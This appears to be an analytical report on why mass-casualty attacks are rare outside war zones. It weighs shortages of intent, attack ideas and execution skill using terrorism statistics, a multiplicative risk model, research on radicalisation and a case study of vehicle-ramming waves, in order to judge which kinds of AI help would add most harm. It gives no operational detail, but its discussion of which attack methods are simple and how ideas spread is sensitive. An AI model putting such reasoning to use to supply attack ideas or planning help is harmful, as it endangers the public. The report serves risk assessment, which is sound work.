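# Ideas, skill or intent: which shortage keeps attacks rare, and which of them AI could end

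## What has to happen before an attack, and what a bottleneck is

A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attempt, by someone acting outside any government, to kill or injure a large number of people at once. Such attacks are rare in countries at peace, perhaps because few people want to commit them, because those who do lack an effective idea, or because they have one but can't carry it out. Which explanation is right matters more now that anyone can ask an AI model for ideas, instructions and help with a plan, because help with one step adds little harm if that step wasn't what held attackers back.

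It seems odd that attacks are so rare. Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism researcher, described the puzzle in RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), written days after the London Bridge attack. Vehicles and knives are everywhere, firearms are easy to get in the United States, and cities are full of pedestrians and diners. Jenkins used opinion surveys to estimate that roughly 60,000 men in the United States might sympathise with violent jihadist groups. In the nearly 16 years since September 11, 2001, 25 home-grown jihadists had carried out attacks there, or about one for every 2,400 sympathisers. The 60,000 is a rough estimate, since approving of a group in a survey takes no commitment, but even if it were ten times too high, attacks would still be surprisingly rare.

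Terrorism counts give the most usable base rate, but they fit the subject only loosely, because most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody and the counts often exclude massacres with no political aim. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, the lowest death toll in a series that starts in 2007. Just under 70 per cent of those deaths occurred in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Only one attack killed more than 100 people. Western countries together had 53 attacks and 57 deaths, a bad year by recent standards.

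More than nine in ten of the 2025 deaths were in countries with a war or a minor conflict, where armed groups hold territory, run long campaigns and use terrorism as one of their tactics. The institute calls a conflict a war if it kills more than 1,000 people in a year, and a minor conflict if it kills between 25 and 1,000. Its text puts only about 1 per cent of the deaths outside these countries, but its own breakdown gives 3,824 deaths in countries at war and 1,313 in countries with minor conflicts, which together are 92 per cent of the total. An article on the institute's website, Vision of Humanity's *Countries most impacted by terrorism in 2026*, gives 93 per cent.

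The puzzle is why attacks are so rare everywhere else. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 22 completed attacks in the European Union in 2025. They killed six people, in a population of some 450 million.

### From wanting to doing

A threat chain is the sequence of steps from wanting to do harm to doing it, each of which can fail. This report divides it into three parts.

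Intent is a settled willingness to cause mass harm, strong enough to lead to preparation. Most of the sympathisers in Jenkins's estimate would not meet this definition, because they watch, post and threaten online but don't go on to prepare an attack.

Ideation means thinking of a method and a kind of target, before any detailed planning. The idea need not be new, so someone who copies an attack from the news has still completed this step. Psychologists use a narrower term, malevolent creativity, for producing ideas that are both new and meant to harm. They call putting such ideas into practice malevolent innovation.

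Execution is everything after the idea: planning, getting materials, making or learning whatever the method requires, avoiding detection, and delivering the attack. Some of this depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and that written instructions do not fully convey. A lone actor, who prepares and attacks without direction from a group, has fewer people who might inform on the plot but also fewer to learn from.

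Planning belongs under execution, although people often use "idea" and "plan" interchangeably. In May 2010, after a car bomb failed in Times Square, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* that "the actual attack is the easiest part", and that the hard part is putting together the people, the plot and the materials. All of that comes after somebody has thought of a car bomb. If we counted planning as ideation, every case in which an attacker asked a chatbot to help organise a plot would look like evidence that attackers lack ideas, even though that attacker already had one.

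Uplift is what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do with other available resources, such as a search engine, a library or a knowledgeable friend. Researchers try to measure it with experiments called uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The participants are often novices, with little or no training in the relevant field.

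### Expected harm as a product

Risk analysts usually join the steps by multiplication. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use what they call a "standard three parameter risk model":

*expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity*

The attempt rate is the number of attempts in a year, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the average harm from a successful attack, measured in deaths, for example. "Expected" means averaged over many imagined years, so a year with two expected attacks could have none or five.

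To separate intent from ideation, the first factor has to come apart:

*attempt rate = people with intent × share of them who settle on an effective method*

An effective method here is one that would cause mass harm if someone carried it out properly. For simplicity, the split assumes that each person who has settled on such a method tries once in the year, and it ignores people who try something hopeless.

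Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have intent, 10 per cent of them settle on an effective method, and 2 per cent of those succeed. That makes 100 attempts and two successful attacks. The table shows how the product changes when one factor changes at a time.

| Change | People with intent | Share with an effective method | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 2% | 2 |
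| Twice as many people with intent | 2,000 | 10% | 2% | 4 |
| Twice the share with a method | 1,000 | 20% | 2% | 4 |
| Twice the success rate | 1,000 | 10% | 4% | 4 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, whether the factor is small or large. Execution has the smallest number in the first row, 2 per cent, but that doesn't show that it is the bottleneck.

The two factors differ in how far they can still rise. The share with a method can grow at most tenfold, to 100 per cent, which would mean 20 attacks. The success rate could in principle grow fiftyfold, which would mean 100. But the bottleneck also depends on how much each factor actually rises. If an AI model lifted the share with a method from 10 to 15 per cent and the success rate from 2 to 2.2 per cent, the first change alone would give three attacks and the second alone 2.2. Ideation would be the bottleneck for that model, even though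 the success rate is lower and has more room to rise. If a different model raised only the success rate, to 5 per cent, there would be five attacks and execution would be the bottleneck.

So a bottleneck is the step whose easing would add most to expected harm, given how far it can be eased. Which step that is depends partly on the technology that eases it, so the same product can help decide which AI capabilities to test first.

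The single success rate also combines several steps. Suppose execution consists of five steps, each of which succeeds 46 per cent of the time. An attacker would then complete all five only about 2 per cent of the time, even though each step alone works almost half the time. Making one step certain would raise the success rate to about 4.5 per cent and the number of attacks from two to about four and a half. That is a serious increase but far below the fiftyfold ceiling, which would require making all five certain. An AI model that helps with paperwork but not with the physical steps can improve the odds of only some of the five.

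Severity has to be considered separately because it varies so widely around the average. By the Institute for Economics & Peace's count, terrorist attacks outside conflict zones kill an average of 0.9 people each. Yet a single attack, Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, accounted for 1,150 of the world's 8,654 terrorism deaths that year. A method that almost never works can account for most of the expected harm if it kills enough people when it does work. But choosing a more ambitious attack can also lower expected deaths. Suppose a person who would have tried an attack with a 20 per cent chance of killing two people instead tries one with a 1 per cent chance of killing 30. Expected deaths fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

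### When the factors move together

The table changes one factor and holds the others constant. In practice, help from an AI model would rarely change only one factor, because the people it reaches may differ from those already attempting attacks.

Suppose AI gives an effective idea to 100 more of the 1,000 people in the invented case. The number of attempts doubles, from 100 to 200. If the newcomers succeeded as often as the others, the number of attacks would also double, from 2 to 4. But people who could not find a method by themselves may also be less skilled, less patient or less careful. If they succeed only 0.5 per cent of the time, they add half an attack on average, and the total rises only to 2.5. Multiplying the factors still gives the right total, because the average success rate has dropped from 2 to 1.25 per cent. But it was wrong to assume that one factor could double while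 the others stayed the same.

This dependence could also run the other way. If the people without a method were capable and careful, and lacked only a good idea, they might succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the total would be seven. Which kind of person is waiting for an idea is an empirical question that can't be settled from the formula.

Easier execution can also affect the earlier steps, because a person who sees that a plan is within reach may start preparing when they would otherwise have dropped the idea. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning is likely to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, while the remaining physical barriers limit the increase in severity. They don't say how large these changes would be. They also leave interactions between pathways to harm out of their model, and they point out that this makes the total too low where pathways reinforce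 each other, but that a cause shared by several pathways may be counted more than once.

When the requirements for an attack are as dependent as they can be, only the scarcest one limits the number of attacks. Suppose success depends on a fixed trait and not on luck. Two of the 1,000 people have the skill to carry out an attack, the other 998 never could, and both skilled people already have a method. If AI gave everyone else ideas, the number of attacks would stay at two. Training two more people who have a method would double that number. Further training would keep adding attacks until everyone with a method was competent, and ideas would start to matter only after that.

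The two models differ greatly on which kinds of help are dangerous. In the product model, easing any step adds harm in proportion, so moderate help at several steps compounds. Raising each of three factors by half, for example, multiplies the total by almost 3.4. The same help in the weakest-link model adds harm only at the weakest step. Much of the disagreement about why attacks are rare comes from people assuming different models. Jenkins's statement that for simple attacks "the only requirement is cold-blooded attackers" is a weakest-link claim, with intent as the weakest link. Schneier's answer, that attacks are hard to carry out and that terrorists are also few, fits the product model better.

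Neither picture necessarily holds for every method. A knife attack has a short chain of steps, and almost any adult can manage the physical part. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons have long chains, with steps that many people cannot complete. Attackers also choose their method, and that choice determines how hard the later steps will be. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks that Europol lists for 2025, and nine of those 12 were carried out with a blade. These attackers may have chosen methods that suited their abilities. If so, the quality of an idea depends on who has it, and a more ambitious suggestion might have made their attacks less deadly.

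### Missing and miscounted plots

The factors are hard to identify from the historical record because of how cases get into it.

Of the 1,000 people in the invented example, 900 never settle on an effective method, and most of them would leave no trace. An analyst who studied every known attempt would find that all 100 attackers had a method, and might conclude that ideas are never in short supply. But the records would look the same even if a lack of ideas were the largest obstacle, because they include only people who had an idea. They also omit people who start planning and quietly give up. Because the records include only attacks and the failures that somebody noticed, they overstate the role of police in failure relative to boredom, fear and second thoughts. Jenkins concedes the related point that arrests probably deter others, "although that cannot be proved".

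States do count foiled plots, but inconsistently. Europol's figures for 2025 show three completed attacks and 11 foiled ones in France, one and six in Austria, four and none in Germany, and ten and none in Italy. These counts are a poor guide to how often plots succeed, since they would imply a success rate of 100% in Germany and one in seven in Austria. Some of the contrast reflects different kinds of attack, as left-wing and anarchist groups carried out the Italian ones, mainly against buildings and vehicles. Much of it must come from classification, since each state decides under its own law what to report as a terrorist attack. Germany reported no foiled attacks, yet Europol also describes German police arresting three suspected Hamas members in October 2025, on suspicion of procuring firearms allegedly intended for attacks on Jewish or Israeli institutions. Police had identified no specific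 target. Across the EU, states reported 66 arrests for planning or preparing an attack but only 20 foiled attacks. Several people can share one plot, but the gap is large enough to leave plenty of room for judgment about when a plot counts as an attack.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups of attackers. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that security services foiled 97 per cent of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, against 68 per cent of plots involving only adults, and it attributes the gap to poorer planning by the young. That may be right, but if police step in sooner when a suspect is a minor, they will also count as foiled more plots that would never have been carried out, and the foil rate will rise even if minors are no less skilled.

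Another invented case shows how much this can matter. Police stop 80 plots and 20 go ahead, so attackers seem to succeed 20 per cent of the time. Jenkins estimated that the authorities had thwarted more than three-quarters of American plots, but warned that not all of those would have become attacks. If half of the 80 would have been abandoned anyway, the success rate among serious plots is 20 in 60, or 33 per cent. If a further 300 plots were begun and abandoned unnoticed, the rate among all plots begun is 20 in 400, or 5 per cent.

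Even a perfect count of attacks would not show whether a shortage of ideas, skill or intent keeps them rare. Suppose 1,000 people have intent, a tenth of them have a method, and 2 per cent of those succeed each year. That makes two attacks a year. There would also be two if only 100 people had intent but all of them had a method and 2 per cent succeeded. In the first case, an AI model that gave everyone a good method could multiply the number of attacks by as much as ten. In the second, it could add none, because everyone already has one. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence about people who never attacked, methods that attackers knew but did not use, and where plots broke down.

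## How few people want to kill on a large scale

Many more people approve of political violence than ever take part in it, and that gap is the main evidence that intent is the scarce factor. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes the gap with two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action.

People who don't care about a cause form the base of the opinion pyramid. Above them are sympathisers, who believe in the cause but don't justify violence, then people who do justify it, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to use it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing for the cause, through legal activists and people who break the law, to people who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one isn't necessarily high in the other.

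In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko project this to about 50,000 adults in each country. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of jihadists in either country act, so roughly 99 per cent of people with radical opinions never act on them. Jenkins gives a lower rate of one attacker for every 2,400 sympathisers, presumably because he counted only people who had carried out an attack.

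Opinions and thoughts are poor predictors of extreme behaviour in other areas too. McCauley and Moskalenko cite studies in which about 45 per cent of college students reported suicidal thoughts but only 5 per cent ever attempted suicide. In the studies they cite on thoughts of killing someone, as many as 91 per cent reported having them. People also reach violence without radical opinions, out of revenge, a wish for status, a need to escape their problems, or love for a friend who is already involved. So a count of radicals includes many people who will never attack and leaves out some who will.

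But the gap doesn't prove that the other 99 per cent lack intent. McCauley and Moskalenko themselves suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people act. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who attacked a CIA base in Afghanistan in 2009. He had written furious jihadist posts for months but didn't act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. Neither pyramid counts the people willing enough to start preparing, who matter most here. People who feel a duty to fight may never prepare, and people who have attacked civilians have already overcome every later obstacle.

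### Too few recruits

Recruitment is a more direct measure than surveys because it counts people who have joined a violent group. In *The Missing Martyrs*, Kurzman (2011) used surveys, interviews and militants' own documents to ask why so few Muslims had become terrorists. According to his main estimates, quoted in Cimino's (2011) review for Religioscope, global Islamist terrorists had recruited fewer than one in 15,000 Muslims over a quarter of a century, and fewer than one in 100,000 since September 11, 2001. In a population of about a billion, that is at most 67,000 people in 25 years and 10,000 in the decade after the attacks. In the first five years of that decade, 40 Muslim Americans planned or carried out an attack in the United States.

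Kurzman found that Muslim attitudes towards the United States were largely negative and that neither tougher nor softer American policy seemed to change them much. Some young people admired terrorist leaders and thought jihad was "cool", but rarely wanted to join. He attributes much of this reluctance to competition. Al-Qaeda wanted a worldwide revolution, while nationalist movements such as Hamas and the Taliban offered a fight closer to home, and popular television preachers offered religious renewal without fighting.

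Recruitment figures are still an imperfect measure of intent. They leave out willing people who never met a recruiter and volunteers whom the groups turned away. Terrorist organisations boasted of waiting lists of would-be martyrs, but Kurzman found that the lists were shorter than advertised and that most applicants were unsuitable for missions in the West. Those applicants had intent but lacked ability, so a shortage of skill may have been part of the "bottleneck" for suicide bombings that Kurzman attributes to recruitment difficulties (quoted in The Washington Times, 2011).

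In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer who studies risk, go further than Kurzman. They argue that terrorism is rare outside war zones because, to a large extent, terrorists don't exist there. They reach this conclusion by ruling out other explanations.

Policing is the most obvious other explanation for why attacks are rare. Mueller and Stewart count 124 Islamist plots against the United States from September 2001 to the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 of them in some form, and ten of those were deadly, killing an average of six people a year. The authorities stopped the other 97, but Mueller and Stewart judge most of those plotters so naive and disorganised that, left alone, they might have raised the toll only to 12 or 18 deaths a year. Officials sometimes claim to have stopped many more plots in secret, but Marc Sageman,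 a terrorism researcher who followed the American plots from inside the intelligence community, said he had seen no significant plot that the government disrupted and kept quiet.

Mueller and Stewart argue that deterrence doesn't explain much either. Guards and scanners protect airports and military bases, but someone who just wants to kill people can find an unprotected crowd elsewhere. Their strongest evidence concerns people imprisoned in terrorism-related cases. Most served short sentences and were released, and according to Mueller and Stewart, none then attempted an attack. Prison and surveillance may have changed some of them, but even among people the authorities had picked out for their apparent intent, little of that intent lasted.

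Mueller and Stewart say that mayhem is easy to commit, and so conclude that hardly anyone wants to commit it. But they also describe the people who try as inept, and only ten of the 27 plots that went ahead killed anybody. These claims can both be true if attacking is easy for a competent person but most people who want to attack are not competent. In that case, a shortage of skill partly explains the rarity of attacks that they attribute to a shortage of terrorists. They quote Jenkins, who mentions both shortages in his verdict on American plotters: "their numbers remain small, their determination limp, and their competence poor."

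### What held violent people back

*Why Radicalization Fails* (Simi and Windisch, 2018) used long life-history interviews to find out why extremists, including many who were already violent, had not gone on to mass killing. An earlier account of the project, *Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists* (Simi, Windisch and Sporer, 2016), describes a sample of 34 former members of violent white supremacist groups in the United States, 30 men and four women. Most had hurt people, but none had carried out what the researchers call mass casualty violence, such as a bombing or a shooting rampage.

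| What held them back | Interviewees, of 34 |
|---|---|
| Moral unease about killing people they saw as innocent | 18 |
| Fighting within and between white supremacist groups | 15 |
| Children, partners or work | 13 |
| Drugs and alcohol | 12 |
| A preference for fighting face to face | 11 |
| Disappointment at other members' hypocrisy | 8 |
| A group that condemned large-scale violence | 6 |

Many interviewees appear in more than one row. The moral unease could come very late. One man had already carried a bomb into a church when the sight of the people inside stopped him. Some reasons were less principled, as when one member told his group that he was using cocaine and liked it better than the movement. In a culture that celebrated street fighting, several thought that shooting or bombing people from a distance was cowardly, and this steered them away from mass killing. Past violence was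 also a poor guide to who might attempt a mass attack, since the interviewee who came closest to one had no history of violence.

None of the barriers in the table is a lack of ideas or skill, though the researchers think heavy drinking and drug use also made people worse at planning. This is weaker evidence that intent is scarce than it may seem, because Simi and colleagues set out to study barriers inside the person and the movement, so they were less likely to record practical ones. Former members also have a reason to remember being held back by conscience rather than by fear or incompetence.

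A bigger weakness of the sample is that everyone in it had left the movement and nobody had committed a mass attack. Researchers found the interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, often decades after the events, and Simi and colleagues say the sample isn't representative. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the barriers made a difference. Thirteen of the 34, or 38 per cent, said that children, partners or work had held them back. If 38 per cent of people who did commit mass attacks had similar obligations, those obligations wouldn't explain why the interviewees held back. Simi and colleagues concede that parenthood doesn't stop everyone, citing the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, by a couple with a baby daughter.

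A better design would compare people from the same movement who went different lengths toward violence. *Pathways to violent extremism*, a study of 35 current and former white supremacists, partly does this by comparing people who planned violence with people who attacked on the spur of the moment. But all 35 had been violent, so the comparison can't show what keeps other members from becoming violent.

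### Restraint by groups

Six of Simi's interviewees belonged to groups that ruled out large-scale violence, partly for tactical reasons. One said attacks would bring trouble with federal agents and put off the ordinary white people his group hoped to win over. Another recalled that his group threatened its members with physical harm only over attacks that would give it a bad name.

Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin studied restraint of this kind in jihadist, extreme-right and animal liberation movements in *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (2019). They sort these brakes into five types: a judgement that less violence works better, moral limits, a self-image as people who use little or no violence, a less hostile view of outsiders, and changes in the organisation that reinforce any of these. A group can apply several of them and still be violent, because they usually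 limit what kind of violence members use and against whom.

A group has the strongest tactical reason to limit its killing when it lives among the people it claims to fight for, because it depends on them for money, shelter, recruits and silence. An indiscriminate attack may kill some of them, bring reprisals on the rest, and give people who had merely tolerated the group a reason to inform on it.

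A group's dependence on a population protects that population much better than it protects anyone else. Hamas depends on a Palestinian population, yet on October 7, 2023, it led the deadliest terrorist attack of recent years, against Israelis. Such dependence is therefore weak evidence that a group doesn't want to kill large numbers of its enemies. It also has no bearing on lone actors, who may have no constituents to lose.

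### Whether killing is the aim

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern Branwen infers from the results of terrorism that intent is scarce. He notes that most terrorist attacks kill nobody. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks from 1968 to 2004, only 35 per cent injured anyone. Terrorist groups have had money, time and many examples to learn from, but have killed far fewer people than they could have. He argues that either terrorists are stupid or killing isn't their main priority. He thinks stupidity might explain one group's failures but not those of nearly all groups over more than a century, so he favours the second explanation.

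He extends the point to people in general. Almost anyone could do great damage if they gave up everything else for it, but true fanatics are extremely rare because people value their comforts and ordinary lives. Simi's interviewees with children and jobs are good examples of people with such attachments.

If terrorists don't mainly want to kill, they may want company. Gwern's companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, draws on the political scientist Max Abrahms, who argued in 2008 that people join terrorist organisations mostly for this reason. Abrahms listed seven habits that make little sense for groups with political aims. For example, they reject compromises that offer them much of what they demand, they fight rivals with the same programme more than they fight the shared enemy, and they carry on after their grievance has gone. He found that none of 28 well-known campaigns had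 achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. A wider count of 648 groups between 1968 and 2006 found that only 4 per cent achieved their political aims.

RAND researchers who studied the accounts of al-Qaeda in Iraq found that the group's headquarters in Anbar province had to send local branches about $2,700 for each additional attack, although the materials cost far less. Most of the spending went on members, including payments to the families of prisoners and of the dead. Gwern takes this as a sign that such groups exist largely for their members' benefit. The payments may also have been a sensible way to keep members loyal, since any of them could betray the group.

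Abrahms's evidence is about political success, not killing. An organisation whose leaders simply wanted many deaths would also reject compromise and carry on after the grievance had gone. People who join a group for companionship may also kill for it. Sageman traced family and friendship ties among 172 participants in jihad against the West and found that these ties were central to how they came to act.

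Incompetence could also explain low death tolls. In 2006 Mohammed Taheri-Azar, a recent graduate, drove a rented car into a crowd of students at the University of North Carolina. Kurzman, who teaches there, writes that Taheri-Azar planned to kill as many people as possible, but nobody died. In a database of casualties, his attack looks the same as one by someone who wanted attention and never meant to kill.

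Gwern's reason for dismissing incompetence is also weaker than it seems. Groups across a century can all be bad at killing without all being stupid, because they all have to keep secrets, can't trust newcomers and can't practise much. Mueller and Stewart point out that almost all terrorists in the West are amateurs who have never tried anything like an attack before, and so never build up the experience that ordinary criminals do. We therefore can't tell from death tolls alone whether terrorists don't want to kill many people or don't know how.

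A shortage of intent is the best explanation for why simple attacks are rare. Attacks with knives and vehicles need almost no skill, so if incompetence were the whole explanation, sympathisers who couldn't manage a complicated plot would turn to them in large numbers. A few do, but nearly all do nothing. Jenkins argues in his RAND commentary that it is hard to persuade people from a distance to commit murder, or to do something that will probably get them killed.

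That inference doesn't apply to weapons that take rare skills to make, because people who want to use one but have no idea how to begin don't appear in the record, however many there are.

Intent and ability may also be linked. In a 2010 study that McCauley and Moskalenko summarise, Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. The radicals were more likely to have been to university and had a job. Perhaps people with the education and discipline to carry out a difficult attack usually have more to lose by it. If so, today's attackers are less capable than the average person, and outside help with carrying out an attack could make more difference to them than their record suggests. The samples are small, though, and many terrorists of the 1970s came from middle-class and professional families.

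### The few who would be enough

A handful of people can cause a catastrophe, so a low average number of willing attackers, or a low average death toll, doesn't rule one out. Mueller and Stewart count 3,463 people killed by terrorists in the United States from 1970 to 2016, of whom 2,982 died in 2001 and 117 in the following 15 years. That leaves 364 deaths in the 31 years before 2001, or about 12 a year. A forecast for 2001 based on that average would have been too low by a factor of about 250.

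Mueller and Stewart have two replies to this objection. The first is that uneven risks can still be analysed, as tornado risk is, even though tornado deaths can vary twentyfold from one year to the next. That's true, but the jump in 2001 was much larger. Their second, stronger reply is that September 11 was an aberration, not the start of a trend, and that people who extrapolated from it were wrong. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not, but none occurred. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or anyone else, at 20 per cent a year, and there has been none since.

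If Garwin's figure had been right, there would have been a 9 per cent chance of getting through the next 11 years without an explosion, and a 1.4 per cent chance of getting through 19, which takes us to 2026. His figure was therefore almost certainly too high. But the record is poor evidence against a smaller risk, because even at 5 per cent a year there would have been a better than one-in-three chance of 19 years without an explosion.

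The usual restraints are least likely to stop the people who matter most for this kind of risk. A group that expects or wants the end of the world has no public support to lose, and at least one such group, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, sought weapons capable of mass killing. In 2025 the FBI began to use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for violence motivated by hatred of society in general rather than by a conventional political cause. McCauley and Moskalenko had already described a similar type of lone actor, isolated and often depressed, with a grievance and experience with weapons, who resembles school attackers more than members of a movement. Such people may never appear in a survey of political opinion or a count of recruits.

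Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people would kill without limit if they could, and surveys can't provide one. If one person in 100,000 wanted to, a poll of 1,000 people would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Ten careless or joking answers in the same poll would produce a false rate of 1 per cent.

Kurzman's ceiling for the decade after 2001 was one recruit per 100,000 Muslims. If that rate held worldwide and one recruit in a hundred wanted to kill on an unlimited scale, that would be one person in ten million, or about 800 in a world of 8 billion. If it were one recruit in a thousand, there would be about 80. But the starting rate covers one kind of extremism in one decade and counts only people who joined, not those who wished to, and the share of recruits who want unlimited killing is a guess. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower than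 either result. It could also change, for instance if chatbots encourage some users towards violence, as critics allege.

Even a few such people may be enough to matter. If, hypothetically, 100 people in the world each wanted to kill a million others and had a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, there would be one such attack every thousand years on average, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If each became ten times as likely to succeed, expected deaths would rise to 10,000 a year, more than all the terrorism deaths recorded worldwide in 2025, even though nobody's intentions had changed. Yet twenty years without an attack would be likely in both cases, with a chance of 98 per cent in the first and 82 per cent in the second.

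## Whether attackers lack ideas

Some methods of attack need no skill, yet went almost unused for decades and then spread quickly after a single attack made the news. This pattern is the best evidence that attackers lack ideas. An argument from online debates about dangerous information relies on two examples of it. Anarchists were already attacking public places when the first trucks came into use, but truck attacks on crowds became common only in the 2010s. American shops had sold painkillers in easily opened capsules for years before somebody poisoned bottles of Tylenol, a popular brand, in 1982. The poisonings killed seven people, and copycats soon followed.

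On this account, the obstacle was psychological. People who carry out attacks can follow an existing plan fairly well but rarely invent one, and a method that seems obvious to a security analyst may never have occurred to them. The analyst assumes everyone has thought of it and so sees no harm in discussing it. If that is right, some people are willing to attack and lack only the idea for a method they could already carry out, and anything that supplies ideas will turn some of them into attackers.

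### Vehicle attacks before and after Nice

Vehicle attacks come close to a natural experiment, in which events change one thing and leave the rest roughly as it was. Over fifty years, the number of attacks changed enormously, while the skill and equipment they required stayed the same. *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019) lists 184 cases in which a driver deliberately hit members of the public. Jenkins also wrote the RAND commentary on London Bridge, and Bruce Butterworth is a former American aviation security official.

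| Period | Israel and the Palestinian Territories | Other developed countries | Developing countries | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1993 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 1994–1998 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1999–2003 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 2004–2008 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 19 |
| 2009–2013 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 2014–September 2019 | 32 | 68 | 25 | 125 |

Attacks averaged three a year from 2009 to 2013 and almost 22 a year after that, with a peak of 36 in 2017.

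In the earliest case, from 1964, an angry bus driver in Taipei ran down four people, three of whom died. In 1973 a young woman ran down and killed eight people at a tram stop in Prague, in revenge on a society she felt hated her. Most of the early attackers seem to have been mentally unstable, and none of the terrorist groups of the late 1960s and early 1970s took up the method. Palestinians began to use it in the 1990s, but rarely at first. In 2001 a Palestinian bus driver killed eight people at a crowded bus stop in Israel, but Jenkins and Butterworth find no other such attack during the Second Intifada, an uprising from 2000 to 2005 that included hundreds of bombings and shootings.

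The next well-known case was in 2006, when Mohammed Taheri-Azar drove a car into people at the University of North Carolina. He had first hoped to join insurgents abroad, then thought of becoming a military pilot, then tried out a handgun but gave up on the permit, and used a car as a fallback. In *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?* (2011), Kurzman wrote that Taheri-Azar was apparently the first of several million American Muslims to attack this way, and that only two possible copycats had followed in five years. Kurzman found it bewildering that so few had done it, since driving into people takes very little skill.

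By then al-Qaeda was trying to change that. In autumn 2010 its branch in Yemen ran an article in its online magazine, *Inspire*, urging readers to drive into crowds. Islamic State's spokesman made a similar appeal in 2014. Neither call had much visible effect. Jenkins and Butterworth count 55 months between the article and the next attack they can clearly label jihadist. People they describe as mentally unstable carried out all eleven vehicle attacks in Europe and the United States in those months.

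The length of that gap depends on which attacks count. Jenkins and Butterworth leave out most attacks on soldiers, while *Driven to Death* (Veilleux-Lepage and Cohen, 2019) includes the murder of the British soldier Lee Rigby in May 2013 and an attack in Quebec in October 2014. Counting those attacks shortens the gap to about two and a half years, which is still a slow response to a call for something any driver could do the same day.

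On 14 July 2016 a man drove a truck into a Bastille Day crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Jenkins and Butterworth count four jihadist vehicle attacks up to and including Nice, and 15 more in the following three years. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) describes a wave of attacks that autumn that killed 12 people and injured 67. Islamic State's magazine *Rumiyah* promoted the method in November 2016 and May 2017, so its editors were responding to attacks at least as much as prompting them.

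But the rise began before Nice. Miller and Hayward (2019), in *‘I did my bit’*, built a separate database of attacks since 1999 and found two waves. One began in Israel and the West Bank in 2014 and was rising steeply by the end of 2015. The other reached Europe and North America soon afterwards. They counted 32 attacks in Western cities in 2017, compared with ten in the West Bank and Jerusalem.

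Better record-keeping probably explains some of the increase. When Jenkins and Butterworth expanded an earlier list of 78 attacks to 184, average deaths per attack fell from 3.6 to 2.6, because the closer search mostly found minor incidents. Minor incidents from the 1980s are more likely than recent ones to have been missed. The count depends even more on how an attack is defined. Israel's foreign ministry reported 765 vehicle attacks in the four years to September 2019, while Jenkins and Butterworth list 24 for the same period. But deaths are harder to overlook, and in their data these rose from about three a year before 2014 to about 56 a year afterwards. Missing records are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

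A better alternative explanation is that more people became willing to attack. Islamic State was unusually good at attracting supporters in the West, and a thousand people looking for ways to kill will try more methods than a hundred. That could explain much of the increase in jihadist attacks. But jihadists carried out only 19 of the 184 attacks, while people whom Jenkins and Butterworth describe as mentally unstable carried out 91, and attacks by both groups rose sharply. Something about the method had changed for people with no connection to Islamic State.

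Vehicle rammings have continued since then but have not become the dominant method. They fell in 2019, then came back in bursts. In *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) count 27 worldwide in the nine months to July 2025, including one in New Orleans that killed 14 people, and see a gradual increase in developed countries.

### The idea was already public

Critics of the ideas explanation argue that if journalists and bloggers could think of these methods, people trying to commit terrorism surely could too. By one recollection, commentators between 2001 and 2005 openly asked why terrorists weren't shooting people in shopping centres, stabbing them or running them over, and no rise in such attacks followed.

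A recollection is weaker evidence than a count, and would-be attackers may not have read those commentators. Better evidence comes from material that was famous or that Islamists wrote for other Islamists. Kurzman points out that *The Battle of Algiers*, a celebrated film from 1966, shows revolutionaries driving into a crowd at a bus stop, and that an online manual from 2006 listed running people over among 14 "simple tools" for fighting an occupier. The *Inspire* article was a third place to learn the idea, and it was written for people who already sympathised.

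The article may not have reached many of them. Miller and Hayward cite an estimate that fewer than 1,000 British internet addresses downloaded it. Later issues of the magazine had nearly 55,000 British downloads in three months, but contained nothing about vehicles. Miller and Hayward use these figures to argue that the article didn't cause the later attacks. The figures also weaken the critics' objection, because if few potential attackers saw the article, it is a poor test of whether they needed the idea. A public idea can still be new to almost everyone who might use it, because each person has time to think of only a few of the many obvious ideas.

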